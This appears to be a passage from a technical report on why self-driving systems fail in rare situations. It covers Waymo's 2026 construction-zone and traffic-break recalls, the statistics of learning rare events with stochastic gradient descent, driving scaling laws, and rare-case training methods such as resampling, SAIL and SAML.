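| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a new recall for closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles |

In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure signs, which is a detection failure. For the Bay Area, Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Wrongly prioritising other hazards is a response failure. The filing does not specify how many of the seven cars each cause affected or what the other hazards were. If one of them was a merging truck, a wrong forecast of its path may have contributed, but nothing in the filing indicates this.

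The autumn's closed-lane failures happened after Waymo had updated its software to address the spring ones. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, and the first autumn incident happened no earlier than 1 October. In explaining the ban, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also said that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May, CBS News reported. The May failures came after the restrictions and planned operational changes of April, although those changes were a response to missed ramp signs rather than to cones.

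The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car whenever it might be in one. The later incidents prove that this was not enough, but the software may still have helped. Waymo's cars had 13 reported events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These similar counts do not rule out an improvement, because the cars may well have passed many more closures in the autumn. The company had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period and, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes, it expanded its California service area in August. The 14 weeks between the return to freeways and 1 October would also be evidence that the software helped if they were free of incidents, but the published counts do not establish that.

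The two recalls may also concern different faults. Waymo attributed the later incidents to "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving. By late November it had no software fix and had instead stopped freeway service nationwide.

One of the two incidents behind the California ban is harder to classify. On 6 November a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles carrying out a traffic break, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. In a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back while somebody clears debris or a crash ahead. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the manoeuvre confused him when he first encountered it as a driver, but he slowed down and stayed behind. The Waymo car may have misjudged where the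 patrol car would go next. It may equally have predicted the weaving correctly but had no way to tell that it meant "stay back". A displacement error in metres would measure only the first mistake.

### When something drops out of view

Waymo filed its second November recall, also for 4,488 vehicles, over a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a secondary account of the filing, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

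The car read and obeyed the officer's signal, but apparently stopped following it when the officer disappeared from view. This is closer to the Tempe crash than to the towed pickup, because the software in Tempe also stopped using something it had already observed. Cruise's car made the opposite mistake at the bus by relying too heavily on an object it could no longer see. A rule for hidden objects therefore has to specify how long old information stays valid and what new evidence overrides it. Training a predictor on more examples of visible traffic would not obviously help with either mistake.

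A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 is hard to sort by step. A Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact. NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations. If Waymo's account is right, the car detected the child as soon as the child was visible and had no earlier movement from which to forecast the child's path.

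Whether this was a prediction failure depends on what prediction is expected to cover. A motion predictor that forecasts only the road users it has detected could not have helped. A driver who knows that children run out near schools might have passed the parked SUV more slowly, even without seeing a child. That driver would be acting on the probability that a child would appear, which requires a different ability from predicting the path of someone already in view.

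### Why the incidents give no rate

These incidents show that failures can happen, but not how likely one is the next time a car meets a similar scene, because that also depends on how many such scenes the cars handled well. Waymo's eleven failures between 1 October and 9 November would be a rate of one in a hundred if its cars passed 1,100 closed freeway lanes in that period, but one in ten thousand if they passed 110,000. Both totals are invented, because nobody publishes the real one.

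Waymo has at least some of the missing figures. Its engineers found the school-bus fault while investigating increased rates of such events, and its safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on a recall. The filing that NHTSA published includes neither rate. An overall crash rate can't replace them. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, but that average could fall while one rare failure became more common, especially one that has so far caused no crashes.

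Even the number of failures is uncertain. The 13 construction-zone events of the spring fell on only three days, and when seven cars with the same software enter closed lanes on one day, the events are not independent tests. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harm involving AI systems, groups all 13 events into one record, so counting records instead of cars would reduce at least 13 failures to one.

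The number of known failures also depends on who sees and reports them. NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses after a media report of a single incident. The Austin school district then listed 19 cases, while Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations that the company linked to the fault it had found. Witnesses are more likely to report a car that passes a stopped school bus or drives through a work site than one that brakes because it wrongly predicted that a cyclist would turn.

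Public records are especially poor at showing how often forecasts fail, because a wrong forecast does no harm if the planner leaves enough room, and nobody outside the company hears of it. The bus and pickup cases became public because the car hit something after a wrong forecast. The table contains only two clear forecast failures, but this is weak evidence that forecasts seldom fail on the road. The long list of Waymo cases also doesn't show that its cars are worse than its competitors', since a larger fleet meets more rare scenes.

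The explanations also deserve some caution because they come mainly from the companies, except in Tempe, where the NTSB published a timeline. Waymo left the cause field blank in its reports on school buses, the flooded road and construction zones, so this report sorts those cases using Waymo's descriptions of the defect and the events. An outside investigator with the sensor logs might assign some of these cases, most likely the construction zones, to a different step.

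## Why does ordinary driving data teach a model so little about rare events?

Training adjusts a model to minimize its average error over all recorded examples. A situation that makes up a millionth of the examples gets roughly a millionth of the weight, however dangerous it is.

For many driving models, the error, or loss, is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose one example in a million shows a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.001. Raising the probability to 0.5 would cut the loss on that example from 6.9 to 0.7, but it would lower the average over all examples by only 0.000006. Lowering the loss on every ordinary example by 0.00001 would reduce the average more, even though it would make no noticeable difference on the road.

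Models are usually trained by gradient descent. A model contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each one, the computer calculates how the loss would change if the number rose slightly. Together, these rates of change form the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take too long, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random batch. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used batches of 512 examples. At that size, a one-in-a-million example appears in about one batch in 2,000.

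Rare examples would be slow to learn even if every training step used the whole dataset. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a toy problem in which each kind of example has its own parameter. If a kind makes up a share π of the data and the step size is α, each step multiplies the distance between its parameter and the best value by (1 − απ). With α = 1, that distance halves in one step for a kind that makes up half the data, but takes about 693,000 steps to halve for a one-in-a-million kind. Larger steps do not solve the problem, because they make the parameters for common examples overshoot.

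### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng describe a second difficulty, which comes from estimating the gradient from random samples. They call it the "curse of rarity" and prove a theorem about it.

Let p be the probability that a training example contains the rare event, and define the event's rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, so that a one-in-a-million event has r = 6. Let Y be the gradient for one parameter from one randomly drawn example. The ordinary estimator averages Y over a batch. The rare-only estimator averages Y·I over the same batch, where I is 1 for a rare example and 0 for an ordinary one.

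The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Cancellation: the gradients of the ordinary examples average to zero, so E[Y·(1 − I)] = 0.
- Equal size: squared gradients are as large, on average, in rare examples as in all examples, so E[Y²·I] = p·E[Y²].

The proof is short.

1. By cancellation, both estimators have the same average, m = E[Y] = E[Y·I].
2. The variance of Y·I is E[Y²·I] − m², which equals p·E[Y²] − m² by the equal-size assumption.
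3. Since p is less than 1, m² is at least p·m². The variance of Y·I is therefore at most p·(E[Y²] − m²), or p times the variance of Y.
4. Dividing by p = 10⁻ʳ gives Var(Y) ≥ 10ʳ · Var(Y·I). Averaging over a batch of n examples divides both variances by n and leaves the ratio unchanged.

For r = 6, the ordinary estimator has at least a million times the variance and a thousand times the standard deviation of the rare-only one. Suppose every rare example pushes a parameter by +1 and every ordinary example pushes it by +1 or −1 at random. The average push is then 0.000001. In a batch of 512, the random pushes produce noise of about 0.044, roughly 44,000 times the average push. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal would take about 10¹² examples, or 1/p². The rare-only estimator needs about a million, or 1/p, which contain one rare event on average.

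Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but it is the ratio of the variances that grows. Because r is a logarithm, exponential growth in r only means that this ratio grows in proportion to 1/p. In the example above, the ordinary estimator is equally noisy whether the event happens once in a thousand examples or once in a million, but the signal is a thousand times weaker in the second case. Liu and Feng expect rarity to have little effect on the variance of the rare-only estimator. This is hard to reconcile with their equal-size assumption, under which that variance shrinks with p unless ordinary gradients become larger. In the 2022 preprint, they also point out that the signal-to-noise ratio is very small, which is closer to the real difficulty.

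Somebody has to identify the rare events before a model can be trained on them alone. According to the preprint, these must include near misses as well as crashes, because the model has to learn from successfully avoiding crashes as well as from failing to. Most of a crash recording may also be uninformative, since nothing critical happens until somebody makes a dangerous move. Developers who rely on their own fleets also collect fewer rare events as their vehicles become safer.

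### How unbalanced is driving data?

A dataset is imbalanced when some classes have far more examples than others. According to Liu and Feng, the ratio of common to rare examples in safety-critical perception tasks often exceeds 10⁶, while rebalancing methods, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually work for ratios below 10³. They conclude that driving poses a different kind of problem from ordinary imbalance.

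The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. For the figure of 10⁶, Liu and Feng cite a paper by Kalra and Paddock on how many miles a vehicle must drive to demonstrate its reliability. That paper does not count examples in a dataset. Liu and Feng's preprint gave 10² as a typical ratio in existing studies.

The ratio also depends on whether we count encounters or frames. The invented pedestrian steps out in one of every hundred encounters, or once in 50 miles, so the imbalance by encounter is about 100 to 1. At 25 miles per hour, 50 miles take two hours and produce 72,000 frames at ten per second. If stepping out lasts three seconds, it fills 30 of those frames, and the imbalance by frame is about 2,400 to 1. Rebalancing methods can handle the first ratio but not the second.

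### Noise that does not fade

Liu and Feng's argument is incomplete, because ordinary examples would add no noise if ordinary driving were fully predictable and a model had learned it perfectly. Each example's gradient would then be zero. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) explain why the noise can persist. They work for Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems.

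One explanation is that ordinary driving often has several correct actions, while each recording shows only one. At a junction where half the drivers turn left and half turn right, the best possible model gives each turn a probability of 0.5. When a driver turns left, the gradient still moves the model towards left, with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.5. When another driver turns right, the gradient moves it back. These updates cancel on average but never get smaller. If every driver turned left, the model's probability for left would approach 1 and the updates would shrink towards zero.

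Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then estimate how much this noise slows the learning of rare cases. They train a small network with one hidden layer on an artificial dataset, using SGD on one example at a time. Nine examples in ten are variations on one common situation, which has two equally likely labels. The rest come from a large set of rare examples, each with a single fixed label.

Consider a rare example with occurrence probability p, and the component of the network's weights that has to encode its label.

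- Over T steps, the example appears about pT times. It pushes the component in the same direction each time, so the signal is of order pT.
- The common example pushes in a random direction at almost every step. Random pushes partly cancel, and T of them add up to a displacement of order √T. The input has d dimensions, and only about 1/√d of each push falls on the component in question. The noise is therefore of order √(T/d).
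- The ratio of signal to noise is p√(Td). The network learns the example reliably only when this ratio reaches about 1, which requires T of order 1/(d·p²).

With p = 10⁻⁶ and d = 1,000, T is about a billion steps, during which the rare example appears about 1,000 times. An example ten times as rare needs a hundred times as many steps. For uncommon examples with p larger than 1/d, noise is no longer the limiting factor, because the formula gives fewer steps than the example takes to appear even once.

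To account for the whole tail of rare cases, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common case has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β puts more of the total probability in very rare cases. Once the network has learned the i most common cases, its error ε is the total probability of the rest, which is proportional to i^(1−β) when β is above 1. The next case to learn therefore has a probability proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this for p gives T of order 1/(d·ε^(2β/(β−1))), so the error falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

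The table compares this with a learner that needs to see each rare case only a few times, for which T is of order 1/p. This comparison, which is not in the Mobileye post, separates the effect of noise from that of rarity.

| Tail | Error with noise | Data needed to halve it | Error if a few sightings are enough | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | T^(−1/4) | 16 times | T^(−1/2) | 4 times |
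| β = 1.25 (heavier) | T^(−0.1) | 1,024 times | T^(−0.2) | 32 times |

Progress is slow in a heavy tail even without noise, because the learner has to wait for each case to appear. Noise then squares the amount of extra data required, just as the requirement rises from 1/p to 1/p² in the example for Liu and Feng's theorem. In both arguments the noise comes from ordinary examples, and it persists after the model has learned them because some choices are ambiguous.

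### How realistic are the assumptions?

Liu and Feng's two assumptions are difficult to satisfy at the same time. Liu and Feng argue that the equal-size assumption holds best at the start of training, when the parameters are random and gradients do not yet depend on whether an example is rare. But at that stage the gradients from ordinary examples do not cancel, because they all push the model towards ordinary driving. Later they may roughly cancel, but rare examples will then tend to have larger gradients because the model still gets them wrong. If squared gradients were 100 times as large in rare examples as in ordinary ones, the variance ratio for r = 6 would fall from a million to about 10,000, which is still a severe handicap. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly in practice.

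Cancellation also implies that ordinary examples contribute nothing, on average, to learning about the rare event, but this is more doubtful for motion prediction. Liu and Feng's main example is a safety test in which a model learns to steer simulated cars into dangerous encounters with the vehicle under test. Uneventful driving contains little information about how to do that. It is more useful to a motion predictor, because pedestrians at crosswalks show how people set off from a kerb and how fast they walk, and some of this should carry over to someone who steps out between parked cars. Liu and Feng also note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, so not every learner needs huge numbers of examples.

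The Mobileye construction rules out this kind of transfer even more firmly. Its rare labels can be chosen at random, so learning one doesn't help the network predict the next. Real rare events have more in common with each other than these labels do.

The Mobileye derivation also has a gap. In the solution that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua want the network to find, each hidden unit for rare examples switches off when the common example appears. A unit has zero gradient while it is off, so the common example would add no noise to its weights. The random walk occurs only in units that still respond to common examples, as they may early in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not show how long this phase lasts, so their result is better read as a rough estimate than as the lower bound they claim.

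The limit in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's construction comes from SGD. Each rare example has a fixed label, so a program that stored examples in a table would need to see it only once. The construction therefore doesn't support the "fundamental information-theoretic limits" they also write about.

Most developers do not use plain SGD. Baniodeh and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a parameter with small gradients can still change by a sizeable amount. Kunstner and colleagues trained a small language model with SGD and with Adam, and found that SGD made little or no progress on infrequent words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. They found the same pattern in images when they added about 10,000 classes with five examples each to a dataset of handwritten digits, so that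 rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes even when it used the full dataset at every step, while Adam did make progress.

These experiments show that random sampling is not the only reason rare examples are slow to learn, and that a different optimiser removes part of the problem. They do not show that Adam removes the noise. When one parameter serves both rare and ordinary examples, Adam scales the signal and the noise together, so their ratio stays about the same. The experiments also measured the loss on the training data, where a network can do well by memorising five images of a rare class without being able to recognise a sixth.

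### The exponent for language models

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua support their analysis with the "Chinchilla law" for language models. They write that error falls as T^(−α), where T is the amount of data and α is below 0.1. At α = 0.1, reducing the error a hundredfold would take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as much data.

The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Hoffmann and colleagues, gives a different exponent. Its formula for the loss of a language model with N parameters, trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), is

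L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The exponent for data is thus 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart, refitted the formula, and got an exponent of 0.366 and a constant of 1.82. The Chinchilla researchers confirmed that the original fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early.

In an older paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss falls as D^(−0.095), and the Mobileye post may have confused this exponent with Chinchilla's. The two exponents differ partly because they describe different quantities. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the entire loss, whereas the Chinchilla formula first subtracts a constant for the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. With an unlimited model size, the Chinchilla formula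 gives a total loss of 2.93 at one billion tokens and 2.34 at ten billion. Over that range, the total falls with an exponent of just under 0.1, while the part above the constant falls with an exponent of 0.28.

Only the part above the constant is relevant to the Mobileye argument, because it measures what the model has yet to learn. Reducing that part a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data with an exponent of 0.28, and about 290,000 times as much with 0.366. Both multiples are enormous but far below 10²⁰. They are also uncertain, because they extend the formula well beyond the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and found that its predictions for larger runs got worse as the difference in computing power grew.

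The broader claim that models improve more slowly than theory would suggest still holds after the correction. The post compares its exponents with a classical rate of T^(−1). Hoffmann and colleagues use D^(−1/2) as their theoretical benchmark, and both fitted exponents are also smaller in magnitude than 1/2.

It is less clear that rare cases and noisy gradients are the cause. The post describes β = 2 as typical of natural language, but Kunstner and colleagues state Zipf's law for words as the k-th most frequent word having a frequency proportional to 1/k, which corresponds to β = 1. As β approaches 1, the Mobileye formula predicts almost no improvement with more data, yet language models do improve. Words may be the wrong unit, however. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also offers a rival explanation. It predicts the data exponent from measurements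 of how much a longer context helps to predict the next token and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The prediction agreed with the observed learning curves with no adjustable parameters, and it does not involve noise from SGD.

Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The post, an opinion piece on the company's website, argues against relying on ever more data for end-to-end driving models and ends by recommending Mobileye's own Meteor agent as a way around the problem. Readers can check the derivation on its merits, but the mistaken exponent makes the problem look much worse than the published figures do.

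### What happens when driving models get more data

Driving models keep improving with scale, at least on average. Baniodeh and colleagues had 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. They trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using seven computing budgets, the largest a little over 100 times the smallest. Each model jointly forecast the movements of eight road users over 11 seconds.

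The loss fell steadily as the computing budget C grew. A power law plus a constant, L = a·C^b + L∞ with a negative b, fitted the results much better than a power law alone. The optimal number of parameters grew as C^0.63 and the optimal number of training examples as C^0.44, so ten times the computing power calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. At the same budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because models need a lot of data to capture the less common kinds of driving, but they have not tested this.

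The models also failed fewer scenarios in simulated driving as the training budget grew. For this test, the researchers briefly retrained each model to plan the vehicle's own path, with a rough route as an extra input. They chose interesting and diverse scenarios, so the gains were not confined to empty roads. But a scenario counted as a failure if the vehicle collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A model could therefore fail less often by hesitating less, without avoiding any more crashes.

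These results are consistent with the curse of rarity. Baniodeh and colleagues broke the loss down by type of road user, but not by how often a situation occurs, and they acknowledge that uninteresting driving, such as going straight, dominates the data. If the loss on a one-in-a-million situation were 5 units too high in all 84 models, it would add only 0.000005 to each model's average loss. About 540 of the dataset's 541 million training examples would show that situation. Those examples might come from only about 60 separate events, because the researchers cut about nine overlapping examples from each 30-second recording.

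The constant L∞ is ambiguous for a similar reason. It may represent behaviour that nobody could predict, but Baniodeh and colleagues also consider the limited dataset, overlapping examples and basic scene description as possible causes. Rare situations that the models learn extremely slowly could contribute too, since a loss that barely changes over two orders of magnitude looks constant.

Other studies also find gains from scale, but they disagree on how performance grows with data. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study of end-to-end driving by Naumann and colleagues, in which performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the data was multiplied, and another by Zheng and colleagues that found a power law. Zheng and colleagues also got large gains from raising the share of long-tail scenarios, which suggests that the mix of data matters as well as the amount. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?*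 (2025) reports that larger motion models perform significantly better when there is enough training data, but that scaling laws hold only "to some extents".

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from the Waymo dataset. A model that imitates recorded drivers stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours of driving. This plateau may not apply to larger systems like that of Baniodeh and colleagues, who used thousands of times as much data.

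The researchers then tested whether the models internally predicted where other vehicles would go. They trained simple classifiers to read nearby vehicles' future positions from the model's internal activity, and compared their accuracy with that of the same kind of classifier trained on the raw input. As the imitation model received more data, the advantage of its internal activity over the raw input grew most for vehicles going straight and for a mixed "uncategorized" group. The advantage remained much smaller for vehicles that were turning or reversing. This would be expected if common behaviour dominates training, but turns are also harder to predict than straight driving, so rarity may explain only part of the difference.

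More data also helped the models disregard irrelevant distant vehicles, but it did much less to help them identify the critical one. In simulated near-collisions, the models often formed their forecast of the critical vehicle too late for it to be useful in planning. When Jeon and colleagues corrected a wrong internal forecast by hand, the model's planned path generally became safer, so the late forecasts were at least part of the problem. A model trained on few near-collisions might well react late, but the experiment does not establish that this was the cause.

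## How much does training aimed at rare cases improve prediction?

Ordinary training gives rare scenarios little weight, so most proposed methods train the model on more of them or make each one count for more. Changing only the training, while keeping the same network, usually reduces error on the hardest 1% of cases by 5% to 30%. Some published gains are larger, but they also reflect a newer network or a test that favours the new method. Predictions in ordinary scenarios often improve too, with the main exception being resampling, the simplest method.

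### Resampling and reweighting

To resample, a developer trains a model once, finds the examples with the largest errors, and makes them more likely to enter a training batch. Reweighting instead multiplies the loss on those examples by some factor, without changing how batches are sampled.

Resampling and reweighting produce the same gradient on average, but the timing differs. If an example makes up a millionth of the data and its influence is increased by a factor of 1,000, resampling includes it in a batch of 512 about once every two batches. With reweighting, it appears about once every 2,000 batches, and its gradient is multiplied by 1,000 when it does.

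Rao and colleagues report results for resampling and a baseline, a version of Trajectron++, on ETH/UCY, a set of pedestrian recordings, with forecasts 4.8 seconds ahead. The baseline's minimum final displacement error (minFDE) was 2.54 metres on the hardest 1% of cases and 0.26 metres on cases outside the hardest 5%. Resampling cut the error on the hardest 1% to 2.17 metres but raised it to 0.41 metres outside the hardest 5%. In every 100 cases, that reduces the error by 0.37 metres in the hardest case and adds about 14 metres in total across the 95 easiest. The hardest 5% as a group did not improve, averaging 1.52 metres with resampling and 1.50 with the baseline.

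Reweighting had a milder effect than resampling. It reduced the error on the hardest 1% only to 2.47 metres and left the error on the easiest 95% at 0.26 metres. The difference may be due to a stronger resampling setting, since the comparison includes only one setting for each method.

Resampling can harm ordinary forecasts because the model sees the same few recordings repeatedly and learns their incidental details. Park, Surana and colleagues (2025) give this explanation in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* for the losses they measured on the larger Waymo and Argoverse 2 datasets. Those losses were much smaller, with overall minFDE rising by 2 to 5%.

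Both methods also distort the model's probabilities. None of these comparisons would reveal this, because minFDE ignores probabilities. Suppose one in a hundred pedestrians beside a gap steps out, and a developer shows the model those examples ten times as often. The training data then contains ten people who step out for every 99 who do not, and the model learns a probability of about 9% for something that happens 1% of the time. A planner that relied on this number would brake too often. A developer who knows the factor can correct the error by dividing the predicted odds by ten. The correction is harder when the developer selects examples by the size of the model's error on them, because no single factor then applies to each outcome.

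### Contrastive learning and SAIL

A motion predictor first turns a scene into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then turns the representation into paths. If a car about to swerve has nearly the same representation as a car going straight, the second step cannot tell them apart. Contrastive learning adds a loss that pulls the representations of similar scenes together and pushes those of different scenes apart:

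L = −ln [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between two versions of the same scene, each sᵢ⁻ is the similarity to a different scene, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts. Suppose τ is 0.1 and two versions of a swerve have a similarity of 0.8. A car going straight whose similarity to the swerve is 0.6 produces a loss of 0.13. If its similarity were 0.2, the loss would be 0.002, so training concentrates on scenes that are easy to confuse.

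Rao and colleagues built SAIL around this idea. Its training works as follows:

1. Before training, the researchers score every recorded path for difficulty (the minFDE of Trajectron++), risk (inverse time to collision) and complexity (how abruptly the acceleration and heading change).
2. A small network uses the three scores to choose one of four ways to alter the recorded history. It can smooth out minor wobbles, shift the whole path, delete random points or keep only one stretch.
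3. A first contrastive loss pulls the original and altered versions together and pushes them away from the other scenes that resemble them most.
4. After ten passes through the data, a clustering algorithm sorts the representations into five groups, and it repeats this every five passes. A second contrastive loss pulls members of the same group together, especially those that are still far apart.
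5. Throughout, the network also learns to estimate the three scores from the history and the map. It uses the features behind those estimates when it forecasts paths, because a vehicle on the road has no recorded future from which to calculate the scores.

The altered histories and contrastive losses are used only during training, so they don't slow the finished predictor. SAIL takes 18 milliseconds to forecast the paths of 12 road users on one graphics card.

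### Why SAIL's gain is 28.8% in one test and 8.4% in another

The larger figure comes from two-second forecasts on nuScenes. Every predictor is scored on the same list of hardest cases, which is determined by the baseline's errors. The table gives minFDE in metres. FEND is another contrastive method, CSD uses clustering and specialised decoders, and AMD is SAIL's predecessor from the same group.

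| Predictor | Hardest 1% | Hardest 5% | Remaining 95% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ version (baseline) | 4.43 | 2.41 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Baseline with contrastive learning | 2.85 | 1.48 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| FEND | 2.50 | 1.31 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| CSD | 2.22 | 1.18 | not given | 0.30 |
| AMD | 1.66 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| SAIL | 1.58 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

SAIL's 28.8% improvement on the hardest 1% is relative to CSD. The SAIL paper's comparison leaves out AMD, whose figures appear in Rao and colleagues' earlier paper. SAIL improves on AMD by 4.8% on the hardest 1%, and AMD is slightly more accurate in the other three columns. SAIL's lead also depends on tuning, because with four clusters instead of five, its error on the hardest 1% is 1.70 metres, which is worse than AMD's.

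The other test measures each predictor's error on its own worst cases when predicting six seconds ahead. On the worst 1%, SAIL's minFDE is 8.4% lower than that of Q-EANet, the next best predictor.

Part of the difference between the two gains comes from whether the worst cases are ranked again after the new method is applied. Suppose the worst 100 of 10,000 cases have errors of 20 metres each and the next 50 have errors of 14 metres. A new method cuts the error in 50 of the worst cases to 2 metres and leaves the rest unchanged. Across the original 100 cases, the average error falls from 20 to 11 metres, a gain of 45%. If the researchers rank the cases again, the 50 improved cases leave the worst 100 and the next 50 replace them. The average is then 17 metres, a gain of 15%.

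SAIL's training also gives it an advantage on the fixed list. One of the three scores it learns to estimate is the error of Trajectron++, which defines the hardest cases in the first test. SAIL is not given the test answers, but it is trained to recognise the kind of case that the test selects. When Rao and colleagues removed the training on the three scores, SAIL's error on the hardest 1% rose from 1.58 to 2.10 metres, the largest rise from removing any single component.

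The six-second test also gives drivers time to change plans, and the recorded motion might give no sign of the new plan. It allows five modes, while the two-second test probably allows 25. SAIL is the only design that appears in both comparisons. These results don't show how much each cause contributes.

The 8.4% figure better indicates how bad SAIL's errors still get. Neither figure isolates the effect of the training method, because the models SAIL was compared with also have different networks.

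### Do the special components help rare cases in particular?

Rao and colleagues tested their model, AMD, without any of the four components they had designed for the long tail. Its error on the hardest 1% of cases was 2.41 metres, compared with 4.43 for the Trajectron++ baseline and 1.66 for the full AMD. So nearly three quarters of the drop from the baseline came from the rest of the network, though that share is inflated because the hardest cases were selected using the baseline's errors.

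The four components account for the remaining drop from 2.41 to 1.66 metres, or 31%. Although they were designed for rare cases, they also reduced the error on the easiest 95% of cases by a similar proportion, from 0.23 to 0.16 metres, or 30%.

SAIL shows the same pattern. Adding back its first contrastive loss reduces the error by 14% on both the hardest 1% of cases and the easiest 95%. Adding back the clustering that updates during training reduces it by 8% and 10%, respectively. Only the training on the three scores helps the hardest cases noticeably more, with a reduction of 25% against 21% for the easiest. The errors on easy cases are so small that rounding to the centimetre affects these percentages, but there is little sign that any of these methods helps mainly in the hardest cases. They are still useful to developers because they also improve forecasts in ordinary traffic.

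The fairest way to measure the effect of contrastive learning is to add it to an existing network and change nothing else. Adding it to Trajectron++ reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by 36% on nuScenes but only 8% on ETH/UCY. The way these cases were chosen probably inflates both figures. Park and colleagues found reductions of 12 to 14% with two newer networks.

Training aimed at rare cases cannot prevent some failures. In one group of SAIL's failures, a vehicle braked hard for something hidden by other objects, but SAIL predicted that the vehicle would continue at a constant speed. The recorded motion contained no sign of the hazard, so a better representation of that motion could not have helped.

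### Meta-learning and SAML

Meta-learning trains a model to forecast well after one more small adjustment on a few examples, rather than immediately, as in ordinary training. Researchers hope this will let a model learn a rare manoeuvre from only a handful of recordings.

SAML, by Rao and colleagues, applies meta-learning to a memory of "prototypes", each a representation of one category of motion. It first scores the recent motion for sudden changes of speed, curvature, irregular timing and risk of collision, and combines these into a Tail Index. It then compares the scene with the prototypes and divides its attention among the categories. If g is the initial division and b is a fixed bias towards rare categories, the final division is

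g′ = λg + (1 − λ)b, with λ = σ(γ(s − ρ)),

where s is the similarity to the closest prototype, ρ is a threshold that the model learns, γ sets how abruptly the change happens, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose γ is 10 and ρ is 0.7. A scene with a similarity of 0.9 to some prototype gives λ = 0.88, so the initial division mostly stands. A scene with a best similarity of 0.4 gives λ = 0.05, and the rare categories get nearly all the weight. (Rao and colleagues write that the override happens when a rare prototype matches strongly, but their formula produces it when nothing matches well.)

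Training then has two loops. The inner loop moves the prototypes one small step to fit the current examples. The outer loop adjusts the rest of the model so that forecasts made with the moved prototypes are accurate.

On its own worst 1% of cases, SAML has the lowest error the group has published, at 14.72 metres compared with 17.21 for SAIL. It is less clear whether meta-learning is the reason. The error was 18.15 metres without the two-loop training, 19.21 without the override, 19.17 without the Tail Index, and 19.18 with a different scene encoder. Removing or replacing any one of these four parts therefore eliminated most or all of SAML's advantage over other predictors, even though the encoder has nothing specifically to do with rare events. The parts may work only in combination, or the full model may simply be better tuned than the variants. Rao and colleagues give one figure per variant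 and don't indicate how much the results vary between training runs.

The test with half the training data is the most relevant to whether SAML can learn from few examples, and SAML did poorly. Its error on its worst 1% of cases rose 31%, making it less accurate by this measure than AMD or Q-EANet trained on all the data.

A model can recognise an unusual scene and still forecast the wrong movement. In one of SAML's failures, a car stood at an angle that suggested it was about to back into a parking space. SAML forecast that it would reverse, but the driver moved forward slightly to adjust the car's position.

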